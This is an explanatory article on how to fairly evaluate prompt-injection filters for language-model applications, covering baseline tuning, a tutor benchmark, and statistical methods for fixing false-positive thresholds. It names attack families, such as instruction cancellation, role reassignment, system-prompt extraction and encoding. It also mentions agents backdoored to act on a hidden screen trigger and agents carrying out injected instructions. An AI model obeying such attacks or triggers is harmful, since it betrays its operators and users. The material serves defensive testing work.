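In three other areas of machine learning, part of the reported progress came from weak or poorly tuned baselines. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned several language-model designs with the same large automated search. The standard LSTM, an older design, outperformed more recent models that had seemed to improve on it. Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, found that most variants of one type of image generator reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods often outperformed six of those seven.

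A setting is reasonable for a baseline if an operator with the documentation and a modest set of labelled texts could plausibly have arrived at it. Tuning a baseline in a way that no user would is a mistake because it can make the baseline look too good or too bad. The baseline can look too good if the evaluator gives it a separate threshold for every test set, since an operator would have to run mixed traffic at one setting. It can look too bad if the evaluator turns it to its strictest level and then criticises its false alarms, or tunes it to use up an allowance of false positives and then compares it with a filter praised for having none.

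### The tutor benchmark

Maiorano built the benchmark for a tutor that guides students through programming exercises. The attacker is a student with no inside access who wants the finished solution. The attacks fall into six families:

- cancelling the tutor's instructions
- giving it a new role
- hiding the request in an output format
- escalating over several turns
- extracting its hidden instructions
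- disguising the request by encoding it

The queries are in English and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model helped generate them, and people reviewed them. They don't come from real students.

The test set has 480 queries, 369 of them attacks and 111 benign. The benign ones include questions about concepts and requests for hints or help with a bug. A further 20% of the original data served as a calibration set, which Maiorano used only to choose thresholds for outside classifiers.

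Maiorano's own filter is a pipeline of four layers. The first applies the 30 regular expressions and blocked 112 attacks on its own. The other three check the structure of the tutor's output, look for attempts to break out of the markers around a student's input, and watch for repeated attempts within a session. The session layer blocked nothing in this test because each query stood alone. Together, the layers blocked 198 attacks, missed 171 and flagged no benign queries.

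One baseline is the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. The other is NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a language-model application. In this test, it sent queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows the settings that matter most for the comparison. The baselines' counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Filter and setting | Attacks missed, of 369 | Benign queries flagged, of 111 |
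|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's pipeline | 171 (46.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.5 | 207 (56.1%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.05 | 150 (40.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.031 | 142 (38.5%) | 4 (3.6%) |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 9 (2.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0 (0%) | 18 (16.2%) |

The paper's main results use a threshold of 0.031 for Prompt Guard 2 and the balanced setting for NeMo. Maiorano chose 0.031 on the calibration set, aiming for at most 1% false positives. The sweep table labels this value "default", but it is the paper's own default, and Meta's sample code in effect uses 0.5. Maiorano therefore treated the three filters differently, writing and refining the pipeline for this tutor, setting Prompt Guard 2's threshold from the calibration set, and running NeMo at a named level.

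How the pipeline compares with Prompt Guard 2 depends on the policy:

| Policy | Prompt Guard 2 threshold | Prompt Guard 2 compared with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.5 | 36 more misses, equal false positives |
| At most 1% false positives on calibration data | 0.031 | 29 fewer misses, 4 more false positives |
| Matched at no false positives in the test | 0.05 | 21 fewer misses, equal false positives |
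| Whole curve | All | Curve passes above the pipeline's operating point |

At default settings, the pipeline is better. With the calibrated threshold, neither filter is better on both error rates, so a tutor's operator would have to decide whether stopping 29 more attacks is worth blocking four more harmless questions. In the matched comparison, Prompt Guard 2 is better. Choosing the threshold by F1 would change Prompt Guard 2's setting again. Of the 11 thresholds in the sweep, 0.01 gives the best F1, about 0.78, with 133 misses and the same four false positives.

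NeMo's results also change with its setting. In the main results, it stops every attack but blocks about one harmless question in six, a rate Maiorano considers unsuitable for teaching. With its permissive setting, NeMo has no false positives and misses only nine attacks, compared with 171 for the pipeline. At equal false-positive rates, the pipeline comes last of the three filters. The main comparison alone would wrongly suggest that NeMo can achieve a low miss rate only by raising many false alarms.

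The calibration of Prompt Guard 2 shows that tuning doesn't always help a baseline. The procedure allowed a false-positive rate of up to 1% in exchange for more detections, so it lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.031. On the test set, this prevented 65 misses but added four false positives. The paper then emphasises that the pipeline has no false positives. If the aim was to avoid them altogether, Prompt Guard 2 should have been tuned for that too.

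The sweep also conflicts with the text beside it, where Maiorano writes that even aggressive thresholding doesn't bring Prompt Guard 2 to the pipeline's 46.3% misses with no false positives "while preserving low latency". At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard 2 has fewer misses than that and no false positives. The statement is correct only if it is about latency alone, and the sweep isn't evidence for that, because changing the threshold doesn't make a filter faster.

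The result at 0.05 also needs some caution because Maiorano measured it on the test set. The calibration procedure chose 0.031, and only the test results show that 0.05 would have avoided the four false positives. The useful range is also narrow. At 0.10, Prompt Guard 2 misses 177 attacks, six more than the pipeline, and an operator choosing a cautious threshold in advance could easily have chosen 0.10. NeMo's permissive result also comes from the test set, but its lead of 162 attacks is far too large to come from choosing the best of three settings.

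Chance is another reason not to read much into the lead at 0.05. The miss rates are 46.3% and 40.7%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points before rounding. If the two rates came from independent samples of 369 attacks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.463 × 0.537 / 369 + 0.407 × 0.593 / 369) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, less than the usual requirement of about two. The pipeline's lead over Prompt Guard 2 at 0.5 is 9.8 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Both filters were tested on the same attacks, so a more precise test would count the attacks that only one of them missed. Maiorano published the benchmark's data and code, so others could run this test. Until someone does, the results support the claim that the pipeline detects more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 at its conventional setting, but they don't establish which is better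 once Prompt Guard 2 has a suitable threshold.

Knowledge of the test may also have improved the pipeline's result. Maiorano gives examples of benign queries from the test set and describes repeatedly refining the regular expressions to avoid matching "these educational phrases". If that refinement used the test queries themselves, the pipeline's zero false-positive result has the same weakness as the 0.05 threshold. If it used only similar phrases, the pipeline still had an advantage that Prompt Guard 2 didn't.

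Prompt Guard 2 did well considering that Meta trained it for a different task. One of the benchmark's simulated users is a student with a deadline who makes blunt requests for code. At a threshold of 0.031, Prompt Guard 2 missed 32.1% of this student's attacks, while the pipeline missed 43.2%, even though it has patterns written for such requests. Maiorano could have made the comparison more equal by retraining Prompt Guard 2 on the calibration queries, or by training a small classifier on them from scratch.

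### Speed as a reason to prefer the pipeline

Maiorano responds to these comparisons by pointing to the pipeline's speed. It took 2.5 ms per query on average, compared with about 74 ms for Prompt Guard 2 and about 1.7 seconds for NeMo's permissive setting. In the paper's conclusion, Maiorano describes the pipeline as the only tested configuration with no false positives and a latency under 3 ms. The pipeline's first layer alone also meets both conditions, at 0.03 ms, but it misses 69.7% of the attacks.

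Speed is a strong argument against NeMo. In its balanced setting, the slowest 5% of checks took more than 4.7 seconds, a delay that a student would notice. NeMo also cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries in this setup. Speed is a weaker argument against Prompt Guard 2, because 74 ms is short compared with the time a large model typically needs to write an explanation. Its speed matters more for capacity. Maiorano estimates that the pipeline can handle about 400 queries per second and Prompt Guard 2 about 13, so a large platform would need more hardware for Prompt Guard 2. These figures depend on the machine, as Maiorano points out, and Meta's smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 would presumably be faster.

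An operator could also use both filters and block whatever either one flags. The pipeline and Prompt Guard 2 at 0.05 each flagged none of the 111 benign queries, so the combination would also have flagged none. It would have missed at most 150 attacks, and fewer if the pipeline catches some that Prompt Guard 2 misses. Queries that the regular expressions block would never reach the slower classifier.

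A comparison can fairly include a latency limit if the author states it in advance and explains why the application needs it. For a tutor whose checks must take less than 3 ms on average, the pipeline is the best of the tested options. Without that limit, speed is one factor to weigh alongside missed attacks and false alarms.

### How antivirus and biometric testers choose settings

Antivirus testers choose settings differently for home and business users. The *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, strongly recommend the most common settings, such as the defaults, so that tests resemble how people use the products. The German laboratory AV-TEST follows this rule for home users. For *The best Windows antivirus software for home users* (2026), it ran 16 products at their default settings in January and February.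 For *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026), it ran 16 products in July and August with settings that the vendors provided.

The difference reflects who sets up the product. Home users mostly leave a product as it is, but a company's administrator configures it, and some business products have all protection switched off until then. LLM applications are closer to the business case, since a developer has to install the filter and decide what happens after an alarm. Many developers will still keep the threshold from the documentation, which is a reason to test safety filters at the default too.

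Letting vendors choose their own settings could lead to abuse, which AV-Comparatives limits in its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). The laboratory invites every vendor to configure its product and publishes the relevant changes from the defaults. CrowdStrike set its product to the maximum, "Extra Aggressive", while K7 kept its defaults. Each vendor also has to use the same settings in all of the year's business tests. Otherwise, the laboratory explains, a vendor could choose maximum protection for the protection test and maximum speed for the performance test.

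AV-Comparatives also limits false alarms. To be certified, a product must block at least 90% of the threats in each protection test and raise no false alarms on common business software. Over four months of testing, it must have fewer than 50 false alarms on clean software and websites, and at most 125 on non-business software. Products within these limits can still have different false-alarm rates, so this isn't a matched comparison. However, AV-Comparatives publishes the numbers of blocked threats and false alarms, so readers can judge the trade-off. In the spring test, Elastic's product blocked all 200 threats with six false alarms, Microsoft's blocked 198 with none, and ManageEngine's blocked 196 with 16.

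These rules would have changed the tutor comparison. If Meta and NVIDIA had configured their filters for a tutor where false alarms are a serious problem, NVIDIA would probably not have chosen a setting that blocks one harmless question in six. Allowing only one setting would also have ruled out reporting a filter's miss rate from one row of the table and its false-positive rate from another.

Biometric testing uses matched comparisons. A face-recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Its false-match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that it accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. In its face-recognition evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false-match rate, such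 as one in a million, and then compares the false non-match rates. Developers can use any scale for their scores because the evaluator finds the threshold.

Such a strict target requires many millions of comparisons between different people. Tests of safety filters are rarely large enough to support a similar target. The tutor benchmark has 111 benign queries, so a single false positive gives a rate of 0.9%. It is too small to match filters at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or to distinguish a filter with that rate from one at 0.05%.

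AMTSO has since extended its guidance to products that protect AI agents, and adopted the new guidelines on September 2, 2026, according to its *Documents*. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) tells testers to measure false positives and to judge a product by what it claims to protect against. Under the draft, a test case normally counts only if the attack succeeds with the product switched off, and failing to detect an attack that can't cause harm even without the product isn't a missed detection.

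By that standard, the tutor benchmark's miss rates overstate the danger. Maiorano sent the pipeline's 171 missed attacks to GPT-4.1 with instructions to act as a tutor. The model provider's own filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automated check found no leaked solution in any answer, though Maiorano warns that it may overlook subtle leaks. None of the 171 attacks would count as a missed detection for this tutor under the draft's condition, and the same may be true of some attacks that the filters blocked. The miss rates still measure how well each filter recognises attacks, but measuring how much harm each one prevents would require a tutor with weaker protection behind the filter.

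### What to disclose

Readers can check whether a comparison was fair only if they know each filter's settings. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to document the security product's version, deployment mode, configuration, policy settings and position in the system, as well as the language model and its settings. A filter such as NeMo relies on an outside model, and changing that model can change the results as much as changing the threshold.

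*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a registry of filter results that uses software to enforce some disclosure. The registry records the dataset version, how the labels were assigned, the metric, the threshold policy and the test software for every score, and treats two scores as comparable only if all five match. It never ranks one filter's best F1 against another's F1 at a threshold of 0.5, and it shows a missing result as a dash instead of a zero. A result can also include a note that the filter's developer trained the filter on the test dataset.

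Such a record doesn't include the effort that went into tuning, which a paper has to describe separately. For every filter, including the proposed one, it should state:

- the threshold or level, and whether the developer or the evaluator chose it
- the rule behind that choice, and how many benign texts and attacks the evaluator used
- how many other settings the evaluator tried, and on which data
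- which examples the developer saw while writing rules, prompts or training data
- any retraining or adaptation to the application, and whether the baselines had the same opportunity

The number of tuning attempts is easy to leave out because tuning often seems like ordinary development work. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting a model's expected performance as a function of its tuning budget. A simple version for filters would report each filter's result at its default settings and after the same number of tuning attempts. If the proposed filter leads only after many more attempts than the baselines had, readers can take that into account.

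A paper should also publish the raw counts and explain how it handled failed calls. If a provider's content filter rejects a query before the safety filter returns a verdict, counting the rejection as a detection credits the wrong component. AMTSO's draft similarly distinguishes a block by the product from a refusal by the model.

Error rates can also be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated published results for filters that rely on text similarity. When the ROC curve had no stored point at the requested threshold, the public code had estimated the error rates by linear interpolation between neighbouring points. For one filter at a threshold of 0.5, this gave a false-positive rate of 50.0%, while counting the flagged texts directly gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500). Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations. Another filter's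 AUROC remained 0.998 because the mistake affected only the rates at a given threshold, not the ranking of the texts.

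## How is a threshold fixed in advance, and how far can it miss its target?

In a matched comparison, every filter should have the same false-positive rate. An evaluator tries to achieve this by choosing a threshold that gives the target rate on one sample of benign texts, the calibration set, but the rate on other texts may differ. Maiorano aimed for at most 1% false positives with Prompt Guard 2 and got 3.6%. Chance alone can push the false-positive rate to several times its target, even when the evaluator makes no mistake and the calibration and test texts come from the same source. The risk depends mainly on how many benign texts the calibration set contains.

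### The procedure

An evaluator can fix a threshold in advance in six steps:

1. Choose the target false-positive rate and the rule for picking a threshold before looking at any scores.
2. Collect *n* benign inputs from the application that nobody has used to train the filter or write its rules.
3. Score them with the same input format, length limit and output rule as in the final test.
4. Sort the scores and find the rank that the rule allows for this *n* and this target. Statisticians call the score at a given rank an order statistic.
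5. Set the threshold just above that score, so that the filter flags only texts with higher scores, and freeze it.
6. Run the filter once on the separate test set and report both error rates with their counts.

Attacks don't affect the choice of threshold, only how many detections it gives, so a defender can set it without any examples of the attack. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hidden backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small icon, appears on the screen. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so Kou and colleagues used only clean steps to set the threshold for a 1% false-positive target.

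If the false-positive rate on the test set is above the target, the evaluator should report that rate. Raising the threshold and retesting would turn the test set into a second calibration set. Maiorano rightly kept the threshold of 0.031 in the main results even though it had missed its target.

### A threshold above every benign score

The most cautious choice in step 4 is a threshold just above the highest benign score. In the invented example, that score was 0.86, so the threshold flags none of the ten benign texts. The false-positive rate on future texts will almost certainly be above zero, because a large enough sample would include benign texts that score above 0.86.

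To find the expected rate, add one new benign text to the *n* calibration texts. All *n* + 1 come from the same source, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The filter flags the new text only if it has the highest score, so

expected future false-positive rate = 1 / (*n* + 1).

With ten calibration texts, the expected rate is 1/11, or 9.1%. This is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator could have drawn. The set they drew gives one threshold, and its true rate may be far from that average.

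The chance that this true rate exceeds some value *a* also has a simple formula. Consider the score that exactly a share *a* of all benign texts exceed. The threshold's false-positive rate is higher than *a* only if the threshold lies below that score, which happens only if all *n* calibration texts scored below it. Each does so with probability 1 − *a*, so

chance that the future rate exceeds *a* = (1 − *a*)^*n*.

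With ten texts, the chance of a false-positive rate above 10% is 0.9^10, or 35%. The table shows how the threshold improves with more texts. Its last column gives the false-positive rate that the filter will stay below with 95% confidence.

| Benign calibration texts | Expected rate | Chance of a rate above 1% | Rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90% | 25.9% |
| 28 | 3.4% | 75% | 10.1% |
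| 100 | 1.0% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.004% | 0.3% |

With 100 texts, the expected rate is just under 1%, yet more than one threshold in three would exceed 1%. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target needs (1 − *a*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *a*).

This gives a minimum of 29 benign texts for a 10% target, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. No other rank needs fewer texts, because every lower threshold has a higher false-positive rate. *Neyman-Pearson classification*, a 2018 paper on sample sizes, gives the same reason why a minimum exists.

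### Three ways to choose the rank

With more texts than the minimum, the evaluator can place the threshold lower and catch more attacks. Suppose the threshold is just above the *r*-th highest benign score. The expected false-positive rate is then *r* / (*n* + 1). The true rate exceeds *a* only if fewer than *r* of the calibration texts are among the highest-scoring share *a* of all benign texts. The number of calibration texts in that share follows a binomial distribution, so

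chance that the future rate exceeds *a* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*^*j* (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* texts from *n*. Setting *r* = 1 gives the earlier formula.

The most obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold that flags at most the target share of calibration texts. With 1,000 texts and a 1% target, it flags ten. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this rule in a simulation with a 5% target. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and chose a threshold on each set. Only about half the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

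Tong and colleagues propose an "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that gives scores. It follows the Neyman-Pearson approach, which minimizes one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit. The algorithm reserves half the benign data for calibration and doesn't train on it. The user chooses a target false-positive rate and a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance of exceeding that target. The algorithm then calculates this chance for a threshold at each rank in the calibration scores and picks the lowest threshold within the tolerance. Someone calibrating a finished filter needs only this calculation and choice of threshold. With 1,000 benign calibration texts, a 1% target and a 5% tolerance, the algorithm puts the threshold just above the fifth-highest score.

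Conformal calibration, which Kou and colleagues use, has a different aim. It keeps the chance that the next benign text triggers an alarm at or below the target, averaged over all possible calibration sets. The rank is (*n* + 1) × *a*, rounded down, so 1,000 texts and a 1% target give the tenth-highest score. For the same 1,000 texts, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Calibration texts flagged | Expected future rate | Chance of a rate above 1% |
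|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of calibration texts | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal calibration | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Umbrella algorithm, 5% tolerance | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

Conformal calibration differs from simple counting by only one text, and nearly half of its thresholds would give a false-positive rate above the 1% target. This is consistent with its guarantee, which applies to the average rate across thresholds. With the umbrella algorithm, few thresholds give a rate above 1%, but the rate is typically half of what the user would have accepted, so the filter misses some texts it could have detected.

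The choice also affects the minimum number of benign texts:

| Target | Conformal calibration | Umbrella algorithm, 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer texts, neither method gives a usable threshold, and the only way to stay within the guarantee is to flag nothing. (Tong and colleagues give a minimum of 45 texts for a 10% target with a 5% tolerance and 29 for a 5% target with a 10% tolerance. Their own formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

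The umbrella algorithm loses less detection as the calibration set grows. For a 1% target false-positive rate, it needs 473 benign texts before it can let the filter flag one of them. With 10,000 texts, it can allow 83 flags, and the expected rate rises to 0.84%, close to the target.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points, a figure that is often quoted. In its example, the target error rate is 10%, and 1,000 points typically give a true rate between 8% and 12%. With a 1% target, 1,000 points give a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. This misses the target by fewer percentage points, but the filter may still produce 70% more false alarms than planned.

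The two methods are closely related mathematically. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that conformal calibration can also limit the chance of exceeding a target if the user runs it with a stricter target. In the example of 1,000 texts, conformal calibration with a target of 0.5% picks the fifth-highest score, as the umbrella algorithm does with a target of 1%. The paper also gives a simpler procedure based on a looser inequality, but for a 1% margin and a 5% tolerance it requires nearly 15,000 calibration texts, far more than the exact binomial formula needs.

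The umbrella algorithm's guarantee is more useful to someone who runs one filter with one threshold, because they depend on a single calibration set. An average guarantee suits research that repeats the calibration many times, as Kou and colleagues did by redrawing their data splits 20 times. They don't report how many clean steps each calibration set had, but the sizes of their test splits suggest roughly 260. If the steps were independent, about one in four thresholds set this way would have a true false-positive rate above 1%.

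In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) split their benign prompts 1,000 times into a calibration set, used to set the threshold, and a test set. They acknowledge that their threshold, which matches the target on the calibration prompts, has no finite-sample guarantee.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods work for any filter, even if its scores are badly calibrated, because they use only the ranking of the benign texts. But they depend on how the evaluator collected those texts. Conformal calibration requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and the new text are equally likely to appear in any order. The umbrella algorithm has the stricter requirement that the texts are independent and come from the same distribution.

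Generated test data can easily violate the assumption of independence. If a language model rewrites 30 questions in ten ways each, the 300 resulting queries give the evaluator little more information than the original 30 did. Rewordings of one question tend to get similar scores, and a new student will probably ask a different question. Treating the 300 as independent would make the sample seem large enough for a 1% target, when 30 questions are barely enough for a 10% target.

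The guarantees also cover only the average over all benign inputs. A filter could meet a 1% target while blocking every question about computer security, if such questions made up 1% of the traffic. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that without assumptions about the data, no finite calibration set can guarantee the target for every possible input. An evaluator can calibrate separately for a few large groups, such as each language, but each group needs its own minimum number of benign texts.

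Tied scores can make the target rate impossible to reach. Suppose 30 of 1,000 benign texts share the highest possible score, 1.00. A filter that flags scores at or above 1.00 has a false-positive rate of about 3%, and one that flags only higher scores blocks nothing, so no threshold gives 1%. Both rules for choosing the threshold pick a rank inside the tie, so the result depends on whether the software flags scores equal to the threshold. If it flags only higher scores, the false-positive guarantee still holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the exact formula for the distribution of error rates becomes a conservative bound when scores are tied. The filter then flags fewer texts than the target allows, and in this example it catches no harmful texts either.

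If the software flags scores equal to the threshold, as most filters do, using the order statistic itself as the threshold breaks the guarantee, so the evaluator has to enter a slightly higher number. Ties well below the threshold do no harm. For example, Kou and colleagues' detector gives the same lowest possible score to the roughly 95% of clean steps that pass a quick preliminary check, but a 1% threshold falls among the scores of the remaining 5%.

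Wrong labels usually make the threshold too high. If five of the 1,000 texts labelled benign are really attacks with very high scores, the fifth-highest score belongs to an attack, and the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold above every truly benign text. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes this problem and corrects for it by using information about how often the labels are wrong to choose a lower-ranked score as the threshold. At a 1% target, it is probably easier to check the 20 or so highest-scoring texts labelled benign by hand. The evaluator should remove only texts that are clearly mislabelled, since removing awkward but harmless ones would make the threshold too low.

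Some filters sort texts into ordered levels of severity, so they need several thresholds. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, extends the umbrella algorithm to this case. It sets the thresholds one after another and limits the chance that the filter rates a text as less severe than it is. Each limit needs enough calibration texts from the severity level it applies to.

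### Why the tutor benchmark missed its 1% target

Maiorano doesn't state how many benign queries the calibration set contained, but the paper's proportions imply about 28. The calibration set was 20% of the data and the 480 test queries were the other 80%, which implies 600 queries in all and 120 for calibration. Maiorano kept the same mix of attacks and benign queries in both parts, so the calibration set should have had about a quarter as many benign queries as the 111 in the test set.

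With 28 benign queries, a single false positive is a rate of 3.6%, so a 1% limit requires a threshold above all 28 scores. If Maiorano took the lowest threshold that met the limit, the expected false-positive rate on new queries was 1/29, or 3.4%, and the chance that the rate would exceed 1% was 0.99^28, or about 75%. The test produced four false positives in 111 benign queries, or 3.6%, close to the expected rate.

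The miss therefore needs no further explanation. Under these assumptions, the chance of four or more false positives in the test was about 40%, which is the chance that the four highest scores among all 139 benign queries belonged to test queries. The chance of none was about 20%, so another random split could have given Prompt Guard 2 a false-positive rate of zero, and the paper would have described it very differently.

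The estimate of 28 benign queries could be somewhat off. If the calibration set was a fifth of 480 queries instead of 600, it had about 22, the expected false-positive rate was 4.3% and the chance of missing the target was 80%. Maiorano also doesn't explain the choice of 0.031 among the thresholds that met the limit. A higher threshold would have lowered the expected rate a little. Despite both uncertainties, the calibration set was far too small for a 1% target.

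For a 1% target, conformal calibration needs at least 99 benign queries and the umbrella algorithm needs 299, so neither could have given a usable threshold from the 28 in the calibration set. With 28, the lowest target the umbrella algorithm could guarantee at a 5% tolerance is 10.1%. Even all 139 benign queries in the data would have been too few for it to guarantee 1%. The calibration set also contained about 92 attacks, but these aren't used to set a limit on false positives. Maiorano generated the queries with a language model, so a few hundred more benign ones would have been easy to generate, though they would have had to be different questions, not variations on the same ones.

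Maiorano reports a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.2% for Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate, calculated by resampling the test queries while keeping the threshold at 0.031. The interval therefore covers the uncertainty from testing on 111 benign queries, but not the uncertainty from choosing the threshold on about 28.

### When a miss is too large for chance

The same formulas can show when chance is not a plausible explanation. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation monitors, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text, in four settings. Gao set their thresholds using the order-statistic rule behind the umbrella algorithm, with a 5% tolerance. Only the AgentDojo monitor looked for attacks. The others predicted whether an input was high-stakes (MUP), whether the model would refuse a request (LASR) and whether a web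 agent would fail its task (ST-Web). The calculation is the same for all four, with cases that should raise no alarm in place of benign texts. The table shows the results for a 10% target, with expected rates calculated from the ranks.

| Setting | Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Expected rate | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 3rd highest | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 28th highest | 7.5% | 8.7% |
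| AgentDojo | 100 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| ST-Web | 23 | None | None | None |

On AgentDojo, the monitor had to predict whether an agent that had just read an injected instruction would carry it out. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the runs in which the agent behaved safely. A threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores should have given about four false alarms in 75 test cases, but it gave 14. Gao calculated the chance of 14 or more as 0.17%, allowing for randomness in both the threshold and the test.

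Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions, although both came from the same benchmark. The two sets shared no user tasks. The monitor's stricter threshold, aimed at 5%, gave no false alarms in the same 75 cases, so all 14 false alarms scored between the two thresholds. Only three of the 100 calibration cases fell in that range. Gao tested several monitors at two targets, which makes one unusual result less surprising, but a probability of 0.17% would still be significant after correcting for a dozen or so comparisons. In the tutor benchmark, the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one was about 40%.

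In LASR, the monitor detected 81.3% of the refusals with an ordinary threshold aimed at a 10% false-alarm rate, and its actual false-alarm rate was 11.4%. The guaranteed threshold lowered the false-alarm rate to 8.7% but also lowered detection to 77.8%. Some of the test requests also appeared in the training data, so Gao claims no formal guarantee for the full test. The false-alarm rate was 6.4% on the 762 requests that were not in the training data.

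In the ST-Web setting, Gao counted each task template once, however many times the agent had attempted it, which left 23 independent calibration cases. Gao allowed at most a 5% chance that the false-positive rate would exceed the 10% target, which requires at least 29 cases. With 23, even a threshold above every score would have had an 8.9% chance of exceeding the target. Conformal calibration would have accepted that threshold because its expected false-positive rate is 1/24, or 4.2%. Under Gao's stricter rule, no finite threshold qualified, so the monitor raised no alarms, despite an AUROC of 0.874. Gao reported that the monitor had no valid threshold, although a results table could have listed its false-positive rate as zero.

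## What does a threshold sweep show, and can the sweep itself overfit?

Order statistics set a threshold from benign scores alone. An evaluator who also has labelled attacks can run a threshold sweep on a calibration set to choose a threshold, such as the one with the best F1. Once the threshold is frozen, a sweep on the test set checks whether the conclusion would change at other settings. In the tutor benchmark, this check showed that Prompt Guard 2 overtakes the pipeline at a threshold of 0.05.

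A sweep overfits when someone uses it to pick the best threshold on the test set, then reports the result as if they had chosen that threshold beforehand. Part of that result is luck, because the threshold was picked to suit those particular texts.

### Flat stretches

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to test how filters treat hard benign inputs. They trained three filters on 27,093 texts: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and retrained versions of two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each filter five times with different random seeds, which control the random parts of training. After each run, they swept the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on 3,989 validation texts and kept the value with the best F1. They then measured the results on 3,918 test texts.

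The best thresholds for the five DeBERTa runs were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet the runs had almost the same F1 on the test set, with a mean of 0.988 and a standard deviation of about 0.001. DistilBERT's thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, also with little effect on F1. The logistic regression was the same in every run, so its threshold was always 0.518.

A stretch of the sweep is flat when few texts have scores in that range. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard benign inputs scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from just above 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore lower the false-positive rate on these texts only from 37.2% to 32.1%. On a flat stretch, a small mistake in setting the threshold has little effect on the results. The filter can still perform poorly there, and this one flags about a third of the hard benign inputs at every threshold in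 this range.

F1 can also stay flat while the false-positive rate changes a lot. Goehausen and Sousa tested the filter Gate AI, which their employer sells, on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a filter five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data for testing. The best thresholds in the five rounds varied widely, from 0.20 to 0.65, although the paper describes them as tightly clustered. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

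They also compared two thresholds on all the data together:

| Threshold rule | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Best F1 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

When about 73% of the texts are attacks, the second threshold has a slightly higher F1 score, even though it flags four times as many harmless texts. A sweep should therefore show the two error rates separately.

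### When no threshold is good enough

PIDS-Bench has 1,472 hard benign inputs. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from three public collections of chats and instructions, selecting prompts that mention topics such as security or system prompts. The other 600 were written for the benchmark, in eight groups that include security education and role-play. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 and disagreed on whether an input was benign in only one case.

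The table shows each filter's F1 on the ordinary test set and its false-positive rates on the two kinds of hard benign input, at a threshold of 0.5 or the filter's own default. The first three filters were trained on the benchmark's training data, so their F1 values aren't comparable with those of the four released filters.

| Filter | F1 | Collected prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
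| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
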